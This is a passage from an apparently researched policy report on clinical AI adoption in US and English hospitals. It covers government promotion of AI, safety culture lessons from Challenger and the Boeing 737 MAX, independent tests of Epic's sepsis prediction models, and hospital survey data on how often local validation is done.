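HHS has also moved to relax some rules. In December 2025 its health technology office proposed dropping a requirement that certified record software include "model cards", which describe how an AI tool was developed and tested. The change would save suppliers work but give analysts less information for planning local evaluations.

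Government officials also urge the use of AI. *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports that physicians objected when the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Hospitals can ignore such remarks without penalty, but the remarks may still have some effect if directors hear them and ask their chief executives about them.

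### England's approach

In England, the government funds the National Health Service (NHS), so it has more direct control over hospitals. In June 2023 it announced £21 million for hospitals to buy AI tools for chest X-rays and scans, and hoped they would be in use by that winter. In September the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the public body that assesses treatments for the NHS, reviewed one type of tool the government was paying for, software that looks for lung cancer in the chest X-rays of patients referred by family doctors. NICE concluded that the software needed more research.

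The programme missed its deadline. A team led by Angus Ramsay of University College London found that contracts took four to ten months longer than planned, and that 23 of the 66 hospital trusts in the programme were still not using the tools in June 2025. Some of the delay came from ordinary problems such as old computer systems and busy staff. But English hospitals must also assess the clinical risks of any health software before they deploy it, and record the result in a safety case like the one the London hospital wrote for its infusion pumps. The government's schedule left little time for this work.

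| Lever | US electronic records after 2009 | US clinical AI, 2025–26 | AI in the English NHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | No order to buy, but smaller Medicare increases for hospitals that did not qualify | None to adopt | None to adopt; hospitals must assess software risks |
| Money | Payments by formula for using certified software | Research awards; plans for guaranteed payment | £21 million for chest imaging |
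| Lighter rules | None of note; the programme added requirements | Proposal to drop model cards | A supervised scheme for trying out new AI devices |
| Exhortation | Presidential goal of records for most Americans by 2014 | "Try-first" culture; the secretary's speeches | Ambition to be the world's most AI-enabled health system |

Payments, testing mandates and lighter rules affect validation differently. A payment can be conditional on evidence, as HITECH's were on certification, but it also rewards anyone who can meet the condition cheaply. A mandate to test slows every hospital equally, so none falls behind its rivals by being careful. Lighter rules save time only by removing work, and whether that is harmful depends on which work they remove.

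### Promoting and policing the same technology

If the FDA refuses to authorise UpDoc's agent, one part of HHS will have blocked a project that another part paid for. The reviewers may not care about that, but their superiors have announced that they want more clinical AI. A refusal is also visible at once, whereas the harm from a weak approval may take years to appear and be hard to trace to the software.

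Congress has dealt with this conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it before, in both utilities and aviation. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and also licensed reactors until 1974, when Congress gave the licensing to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people, Congress rewrote the FAA's mandate so that promoting air travel no longer competed with safety.

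Evidence that pressure for speed harms a review is harder to find. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied the FDA's drug approval deadlines, which Congress introduced in 1992, and found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons. The numbers were small, and FDA staff disputed the data. A deadline also differs from a duty to promote, although both give reviewers a reason to approve.

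Separation also has a drawback. An agency that only polices is blamed more for approving harmful products than for delaying useful ones, so it may become too cautious. England's experience suggests a partial remedy. NICE was able to publish an unwelcome conclusion about a type of tool while the government was spending money on it, and hospitals could read that conclusion before buying. US hospitals would benefit from a similar public assessment even if the FDA stayed inside HHS.

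Supporters of the federal effort can reply that clear rules speed up safe use. In Dataiku's poll, 51% of chief executives said they had delayed AI projects because of regulatory uncertainty, up from 37% a year earlier. If there were a standard test for sepsis models, each hospital would not have to invent its own, and executives would have a good answer for a board that wants results by December. An agency that wants more AI in hospitals has good reason to write such a test.

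Clear rules can still be strict. Aircraft makers know in great detail what the FAA expects of their software, but it still takes them years to comply.

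## How safety culture resists pressure and how it gives way

Rules for testing new technology protect people only if staff follow them even when there is pressure not to. Two hospitals with identical written procedures can respond very differently to an impatient board because one has a stronger safety culture. Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk when other goals compete.

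### What people do in a strong safety culture

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. They called these high-reliability organisations because they had far fewer serious accidents than expected for such dangerous work. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's deck could halt flight operations without asking a superior. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, and when a sailor on one carrier lost a tool, he reported it even though the mistake was his own. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day his superiors commended him at a ceremony.

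These organisations also let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision. In a hospital that does the same, a junior pharmacist can block a senior surgeon's prescription.

Staff in a strong safety culture report near misses as well as accidents. US pilots have sent such reports to a NASA-run system since 1976, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Hospitals have begun to extend the idea to AI. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, cites 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance counts near misses and declining performance as patient safety events, so a nurse could report a sepsis model that has stopped sending alerts even if no patient has yet been harmed. More reports do not necessarily mean more danger. Amy Edmondson found in 1996 that better-led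 hospital units recorded more drug errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit them.

In a strong safety culture, whoever says a change is safe has to show it. This burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce. If doubters instead have to prove that a change is dangerous, an analyst who distrusts a vendor's sepsis model will usually lose the argument, because only a local evaluation could supply the proof and the hospital hasn't run one.

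Some hospitals now design an AI tool's off switch before launch. Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other health technology leaders explained why to Bruce (2026) in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems*. The switch resembles the sailor's authority to stop work only if the staff who notice a problem may use it or can quickly reach someone who may.

The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records and described their habits, so they couldn't show that the habits caused the records. Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), examined another organisation with an apparently excellent record, the US nuclear weapons command, and found a series of near-accidents that officials had often played down. A hospital also loses income when it postpones operations, while a navy can stop flying for an hour without losing customers.

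### How safe work drifts

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) how an organisation can lose good habits without anyone deciding to abandon them. He pictured work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. Crossing the first makes costs so high that the organisation fails, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can do, and crossing the third leads to accidents. Managers look for cheaper ways to work and staff look for easier ones, and both tend to move the work towards the third boundary.

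People notice quickly when they overspend or work late, but they may not know where safe operation ends until they have passed it. Even then nothing may happen, because complex systems have several layers of protection, and if one fails, another usually stops the error. Each group of workers sees only its own layer.

A hospital's purchase of ambient documentation software shows how this could happen. The hospital starts under pressure from costs and workload. The Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *New CIO Report* (2026), which appears to summarise the Qventus survey, mentions thin margins and a worsening staff shortage. Of the technology leaders surveyed, 94% thought delays with AI would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

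Suppose each doctor sees 20 patients a day for 220 days a year, and one draft in 50 contains a serious error, such as a missing allergy. That makes 88 serious errors per doctor per year. Hospital policy requires doctors to review every draft. At first they spend three minutes on each and catch 90% of the errors, and pharmacists and nurses catch 95% of the rest. But most drafts are fine, and the finance department, which expected the software to pay for itself, asks doctors to see more patients. The doctors start to skim each draft in one minute and catch only half of the errors. Later the pharmacists, who have found the notes reliable, check them less closely.

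| Stage | Errors doctors miss | Errors later staff miss | Errors that reach patients, per doctor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 10% | 5% | 0.4 |
| Doctors skim | 50% | 5% | 2.2 |
| Pharmacists and nurses also relax | 50% | 20% | 8.8 |

Twenty times as many errors reach patients, even though nobody has broken the policy. A doctor who skims saves 40 minutes a day and may never hear about the extra errors.

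An ordinary audit would probably miss the change. When doctors start to skim, the share of signed notes with a serious error rises from 0.2% to 1%, so an auditor who reads 50 notes a month will find no serious errors in most months. The hospital could learn more by planting errors in notes, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Out of 20 planted errors, careful doctors would catch about 18 and skimmers about 10. Someone would have to remove the planted errors before the notes entered the record. Planting errors follows Rasmussen's advice to make the boundary visible instead of merely urging people to obey the rules.

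Rasmussen's model doesn't predict how fast work will drift or where the boundary lies. An investigator can describe almost any history as drift after an accident, so the best evidence of drift comes from measuring how people work before one happens.

### When warnings become normal

Staff often see warning signs as they drift from safe practice. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why NASA had kept flying the space shuttle despite years of warnings, until the Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The joints of the shuttle's booster rockets were sealed with rubber rings, which hot gas was not supposed to damage. From 1981, engineers found damage after some flights. Each time they analysed it and concluded that enough safety margin remained, and each safe return seemed to confirm their view. Vaughan called this the normalisation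 of deviance. She found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures and recorded their reasons.

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. That record was still compatible with a one-in-eight chance of disaster on each launch, according to the 3/n rule for failure-free testing.

The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers challenged their data, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. The engineers later testified that they felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas in earlier reviews they had been expected to prove that a launch was safe.

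Something similar could happen on a ward where six of every seven sepsis alarms are false. A nurse who ignores an alarm will usually be right. After a few months, ignoring alarms may become normal on the ward, and a nurse who responds to each one may look inexperienced.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has all six validation steps and some of the world's strictest regulators, but an unsafe aircraft still passed because of commercial pressure. In late 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. When American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to order hundreds of Airbus jets in 2011, Boeing decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead.

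Boeing's main selling point for the MAX was that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training. It agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the training proved necessary. Boeing's engineers therefore had a financial reason to avoid anything that would make the new aircraft seem different to its pilots.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS followed fixed rules that people had written and did not learn from data, so it was not AI. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between its nose and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down,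 and would do so again after the pilots corrected it.

The FAA's rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe should have prevented this. But Boeing's analysts assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, so they rated the failure as less than catastrophic and accepted a single sensor. In a Boeing simulator in 2012, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing later gave MCAS about four times as much power over the tail without telling key FAA officials. It also got the FAA to agree to leave the system out of the pilots' manual, so Boeing was relying on pilots to handle a fault in a system they had never heard of.

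Boeing made a mistake in the first of the six steps, the hazard analysis. The later tests were only as demanding as that analysis required, so the process could fail without Boeing skipping a step.

The people who might have objected were in a weak position. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve work on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

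In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed soon after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in the same way, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software, called MCAS. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX only after the second crash. When US flights resumed in late 2020, MCAS compared readings from both sensors and pilots had to train in a simulator.

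The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. They wrote that everyone at Boeing who worked on the aircraft could see the schedule pressure, and that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. An expert panel appointed by the transportation secretary had also defended delegated certification as effective. The same arrangement had approved many aircraft with excellent records, which supports the panel's view. Delegation seems most dangerous when the manufacturer has already promised customers a result that an honest review might prevent.

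### What hospitals refuse to deploy

Some hospital executives refuse certain uses of AI. In October 2026, technology leaders including the chief information and digital officer of Mass General Brigham and the chief information officer of Reid Health explained which uses they still wouldn't deploy (Bruce, 2026, *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*). That spring, Richard Zane, chief medical and innovation officer of UCHealth in Colorado, had said that AI there doesn't "independently diagnose, order, or treat" (Awesome Capital, 2026, *Kill switches, guardrails*). It can recommend a treatment and prepare the order, but a clinician has to click "accept".

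Doctors have several reasons for wanting limits on AI. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) lists legal liability, unclear rules about who is responsible, weaker validation than for existing methods, and the belief that treatment needs human judgement. Checking the output may also use up the time that AI saves.

Test results give some support to caution. Researchers at Mass General Brigham tested 21 general-purpose language models on 29 standard cases in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. All the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Newer models may do better, but Succi of Mass General Brigham argued that liability and regulation would remain unsolved even if they did, as Healthcare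 Innovation reported in *Implications of AI Chatbots Performing Poorly at Differential Diagnosis*.

Different events would remove each of these reasons for holding back. A good trial should satisfy an executive who doubts a tool's accuracy, but one who mainly fears lawsuits might wait for a law that moves liability to the vendor, and then deploy a tool that is no safer than before.

Hospitals may also be refusing too much. BCG's *AI Won't Fix Your Healthcare System. Redesigning It Will* argues that advisory AI can't solve staff shortages and that some systems should act without waiting for a doctor. According to Medical Economics, an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* went further and suggested that doctors who oversee AI might make some care worse. The studies it drew on include simulated examinations, which are very different from work on a hospital ward. But if trials on real patients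 gave the same result, insisting on a doctor's approval would harm people. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) recommends giving AI more autonomy on the basis of "evidence, not confidence". For this to work, a hospital would have to decide in advance what evidence would be enough.

Requiring doctors to approve AI-prepared orders with a click may not preserve much human control either. In the vendor's survey that Becker's Hospital Review covered, 75% of health leaders said they relied on people to validate AI's output. (The exact percentages in its summary are all multiples of 12.5%, so there may have been very few respondents.) If doctors accept nearly every order within seconds, the AI is in practice choosing the treatment. A hospital could track how often doctors change these orders and how long they look at them.

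### Does AI spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect this kind of caution to prevail. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* divided a technology's progress into invention, product development, adoption by users, and diffusion, in which organisations and laws change to make full use of it. Where safety matters, they wrote, "AI diffusion lags decades behind innovation" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). Their main reason was that testing a complex model can't cover every situation that will arise in use. In slides on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan added that learning curves, organisational change, and laws and norms limit speed too.

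Narayanan and Kapoor warned in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a tool can be available to millions of people who hardly use it. Most doctors in one survey used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor trusted malpractice law, professional codes and device regulation to prevent widespread irresponsible use.

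Other evidence supports a milder version of their claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that coding assistants took one to four years to become widespread. Diagnostic systems that match human accuracy in research often need three to five more years for approval, integration and training. That delay is long, but much shorter than decades. Even the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that diffusion is slow in safety-critical fields.

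One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples counts partly against them. They cite a sepsis model from Epic, the health-records software company, that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. According to Scientific American, US hospitals had widely adopted the model before evaluations exposed its weakness. The case is a good argument for testing models before they spread, but it isn't evidence that hospitals do so.

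Documentation software has spread quickly. Two-thirds of hospitals with Epic's software use ambient AI, according to industry data from January 2026 cited in ICCN's *The deployment has already happened*. At a hospital panel, nearly every organisation present said it had deployed ambient listening for outpatient visits or was about to, according to the American Hospital Association (2025), though people who attend a panel on AI are probably keener on it than most.

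Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that documentation is a mundane task, so AI's fast spread there doesn't contradict them. This is reasonable as long as someone decides which tasks are mundane before seeing how fast AI spreads to them. Otherwise any use that spreads quickly can be relabelled as mundane, and their claim can't be disproved. The best way to classify a task is by the harm a mistake could do. By that standard an AI that orders drugs is clearly high-risk and most scheduling is not, but notes fall in between, because other doctors use them to choose treatments. Some scheduling is high-risk too. An AI agent that contacted colonoscopy patients cut missed and cancelled appointments by 40% in 30 days, according to the American Medical Association. If a similar agent dropped some patients from its list, it could delay cancer diagnoses.

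Whether staff reorganise their work around a tool or just use it also matters more for the benefits than for the harm. *The partial adoption trap* (2026), a mathematical model of clinical AI, assumes that a health system gets the full benefit only after enough doctors change how they work. But a patient can be injured in the software's first week if an allergy is missing from the record, even if staff have barely changed how they work.

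Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right about AI that makes high-consequence decisions by itself, although their estimate of decades looks too long for diagnostic tools. They are less persuasive about tools whose individual outputs seem harmless.

### When safety culture should hold

Safety culture is most likely to withstand pressure when staff can name a specific hazard, when someone responsible for that hazard can veto the project, and when a failure would be visible. A committee can test "the system may order a fatal dose" but not "the output may be inaccurate". The responsible person's job must not depend on giving approval, as it arguably did for Boeing's authorised employees. If a failure is visible, people can't blame it on something else or grow used to it.

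Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. NASA's engineers had identified the danger to the seals and could see the damage, but managers overruled them. At Boeing, the failure was not fully visible until people died.

| Use of AI in a hospital | Named hazard | Owner with a veto | Visible failure | Likely resistance to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering drugs without approval | Wrong drug or dose | Medication safety committee | Often | Strong |
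| Predicting sepsis | Missed cases, needless alarms | Often unclear after launch | Seldom, since sepsis also kills patients whom staff treat promptly | Moderate |
| Drafting notes | Missing or invented details | Each doctor, for single notes only | Seldom | Weak |
| Scheduling | Delayed tests | Usually an operations manager | Slowly, if at all | Weak |

The ratings are judgements, and regulation could explain some of the pattern, since tools that draft notes usually don't need FDA clearance. A fairer test would compare tools that face the same rules but differ in how visibly they fail.

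An owner also needs a way to test the AI. *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) describes a survey in which most health systems had deployed AI, but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it. The survey covered only a little over two dozen leaders (UPMC Enterprises, *Validation and Trust*, 2026).

Nurses are often the first to see a tool fail, but they rarely have the authority to stop its use. Scientific American reported that nurses in California and New York City have demonstrated against unregulated algorithms in hospitals over the past two years. A hospital could let the nurse in charge of a ward suspend the sepsis model, but the ward would have to keep practising its own sepsis checks so that patients were still screened when the model was off.

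## AI that reaches hospitals through their record system

Many US hospitals acquired predictive AI without requesting money for it, because the supplier of their electronic health records added a model to software the hospitals had bought years earlier. A request for new infusion pumps, by contrast, involves purchasing staff, committees and tests.

The record system's supplier trains a model on records from a few of its customers and then offers it to the rest. The vital signs and laboratory results that the model needs are already in the system. Someone at the hospital sets the score that triggers an alert, chooses which staff receive it and switches the model on. The hospital can still ask a committee to review the model, but there is no purchase that would require a review. A model from another company usually needs a budget, a contract and a connection to the patient records, and each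 of these gives somebody a reason to ask whether the model works.

In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used software from Epic Systems, the leading supplier of hospital record systems, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic did not charge for its sepsis model, and it paid some health systems up to $1 million to use its algorithms, according to an investigation by the medical news outlet STAT, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic replied that its "Honor Roll" programme required members to have a sepsis prediction model, but not necessarily Epic's. But a hospital that preferred another model would generally have had to buy or build it.

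### Hundreds of hospitals before an independent test

Epic developed the sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It released the model in 2018. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Hospitals had good reason to want it because federal agencies judge them partly on sepsis.

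The University of Michigan's health system was one of the customers. Karandeep Singh, who chaired its machine learning committee, became curious about suppliers that disclosed little about how their tools performed. He, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, and in June 2021 they published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the stays.

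Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing produces an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documents, but in Michigan it was 0.63.

At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all stays and missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and doctors were already treating many of those. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 patients flagged. Of the patients whose sepsis the model missed, 60% got prompt antibiotics. In all, staff were late in treating roughly 860 patients with sepsis, and the model flagged about a fifth of them.

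Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from definitions. Epic counted cases as sepsis if hospitals billed them as sepsis, and dated onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the patient's score rises at 12:15, a test that counts the later score credits the model with detecting something the doctor had already noticed.

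The Michigan team discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. In a later study at the same hospital, University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time before patients met the criteria for sepsis.

Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. But the definition did not suit hospitals, which wanted early warning of sepsis, because Epic had trained the model to find sepsis that clinicians had recognised. A hazard analysis, the first of the six validation steps, could have exposed this mismatch before anyone calculated an AUC.

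### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic objected that the Michigan study ignored "required fine tuning that needs to occur prior to real-world deployment", according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021). It also said that Michigan's threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* cites correspondence in which Epic said that two published studies had already assessed the model.

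Michigan's choice of threshold cannot explain the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC takes in every possible threshold. The point about the threshold is fair for false alarms, since a higher threshold would have produced fewer of them, though it would also have missed more cases.

If every hospital had to tune the model first, each needed an analyst and several months, but staff could switch on the free model without having either. Becker's Hospital Review reported that some hospitals saw benefits for patients after refining the model, which took at least a year. Epic also cited Prisma Health, where sepsis mortality fell by 22% after the model was introduced, although other changes in care could have contributed.

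Tests elsewhere supported the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and reported an average AUC of 0.65 for the first sepsis model. Nine of the sites were hospitals in a single study, and their AUCs ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. The two hospitals where sepsis was most common had the lowest AUCs.

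Patel and colleagues also checked Epic's other models. The model that predicts general deterioration had an AUC of 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported. The model that predicts death, which hospitals use to plan end-of-life care, had an AUC of 0.76, while Epic had reported 0.89. A hospital that reads only the supplier's figures cannot tell which ones independent tests would confirm.

Epic began work on a second sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new model used an international consensus definition of sepsis. In company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use.

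In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or above what Epic had reported, and it beat the first version at every site. When the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

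The threshold score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. All four health systems had first tuned the model on their own records, so the study does not show how it performs at a hospital that has not done so.

The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. Wong and colleagues left them out because the second model is unreliable in that hour if a blood count has not come back. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. Including them would reduce the share that the model caught to about 42%, although emergency staff may recognise many of them without help.

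By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the first. Some others had switched it off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*.

### How many hospitals test their models

The national figures come mostly from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association, which asks the person at each hospital who knows most about its information technology. About half of hospitals respond, and researchers weight the answers to represent the rest.

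In 2023 about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias, that is, whether a model works worse for some groups of patients than for others.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, published the federal government's analysis of the same survey and added a year. Use of predictive AI within the record system rose from 66% to 71%. Testing rose too:

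| Evaluation on local data, among users of predictive AI | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 | Some or few models, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Hardly any hospitals seem to have answered "none", since the other answers on accuracy add up to 97%. If the best-informed person at a hospital doesn't know whether anyone has tested its models, the hospital is in much the same position as one that hasn't tested them, because nobody there is using the results. Huang (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Such a large jump in one year may be partly due to how people filled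 in the survey.

The survey may also overstate local testing. Its question is whether anyone has evaluated the models using data from "your hospital or health system", so if a ten-hospital system tests a model at its main hospital, all ten can answer yes. The nine hospitals whose AUCs ran from 0.54 to 0.72 belonged to one network, so a good result at one would have been weak evidence of how the model performed at another. The survey has no questions about whether testing came before launch or what hospitals did with a bad result.

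Members of hospital systems are more likely than independent hospitals to test their predictive AI for accuracy, and the gap is growing. In 2024, 76% of system members that used predictive AI had checked the accuracy of most or all of their models, up from 66% a year earlier. Among independent hospitals that used it, the share fell from 44% to 41%. Independent hospitals were also less likely to use predictive AI at all (37%, compared with 86% of system members).

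Multiplying these figures shows that about 22% of all independent hospitals and 21% of all system members used predictive AI without having confirmed the accuracy of most of it. So although independent hospitals miss more of the possible benefit, their patients are about as likely as others to be in a hospital with largely untested models.

### Which hospitals were first to use generative AI

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) examined whether hospitals that tested their predictive models adopted generative AI sooner or later than others. Of the 2,174 hospitals that answered the 2024 survey, 31.5% already used generative AI within their record system and another 24.7% planned to within a year. The remaining 43.7% planned to adopt it later, had no plans to or did not know.

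The researchers counted how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) each hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models.

| Checks on predictive AI | Share of predictive AI users | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 10% | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 11% | 55% | 21% | 24% |
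| All three | 47% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Hospitals that did all three checks were more likely to wait a year than those that did one. But most hospitals that did no checks were late adopters, possibly because they lacked the staff and money both to test models and to introduce new ones. Hospitals that did all three checks were numerous enough to make up almost half of the predictive AI users that already had generative AI, while those that did no checks made up less than a quarter. All three checks were most common among hospitals that planned to adopt within a year, rather than among the earliest adopters, as the two-stage model would suggest.

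About 80% of the hospitals that did all three checks used generative AI or planned to within a year, almost the same share as among hospitals that did one check. But among these current and planned users, 50% of the hospitals that did all three checks had already started, compared with 78% of those that did one.

That gap of 28 percentage points shrinks to 12.1 (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 19.6) when Everson and colleagues compare hospitals with similar suppliers, size, ownership and finances. More than half of the gap therefore reflects what kind of hospital does the testing.

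Only 6.5% of for-profit hospitals used generative AI in 2024, but 51% planned to within a year, and for-profit hospitals also report more testing than others. Large chains own many of them. If a head office decides for the whole chain, one cautious decision can appear in the survey as separate decisions by dozens of hospitals. The researchers accounted for ownership but not for hospitals that share a head office.

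The three checks also concerned predictive AI. The survey did not cover whether these hospitals had tested their generative tools, or whether those that waited spent the year testing. It supports only the narrower claim that a hospital could be among the first to use generative AI without having thorough checks in place for its existing predictive AI.

### What changed in 2025

In their survey of 2,203 hospitals, Richwine and colleagues found that 77% used generative AI in 2025, which they describe as more than double the 2024 rate. But the 77% includes tools that run outside the record system, while the 2024 figure of 31.5% counts only tools within it. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, slightly less than double. This is close to the 56% of hospitals that said in 2024 that they used generative AI or planned to within a year.

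Richwine and colleagues put the share of hospitals using predictive AI at 66% in their text and 69% in their main table. The 69% is probably right, because 66% used both predictive and generative AI and another 3% used only predictive AI. The share using predictive AI within the record system seems to have fallen from 71% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, but hospitals are unlikely to have removed so many models in a year. The 2025 survey asked separately about AI inside and outside the record system, so some hospitals may have classified the same models differently than in 2024. If so, the rise in generative AI is also somewhat uncertain.

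Other measures of AI use give far lower figures. *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals* (Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis, 2025) found that 27% of hospitals used AI in their operations, 14% employed people with AI skills and 8% had researchers who published on it. The 14% figure matters most for validation because many more hospitals use predictive models than seem to employ anyone trained to test them, though job records may miss some of these people.

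### Supplier, system, money or imitation

Richwine and colleagues estimated how far each characteristic of a hospital was associated with its use of AI when the others were the same.

| Characteristic | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uses Epic's record system | +21 points | +20 points |
| Belongs to a hospital system | +24 | +16 |
| Operating margin in the top fifth | +13 | +11 |
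| Over 400 beds, compared with under 100 | +14 | +9 |
| In one of the most deprived areas | −6 | −6 |

Huang's estimates for predictive AI in 2023 and 2024 are similar, at 21 points for using one of the leading record suppliers and 27 points for belonging to a hospital system.

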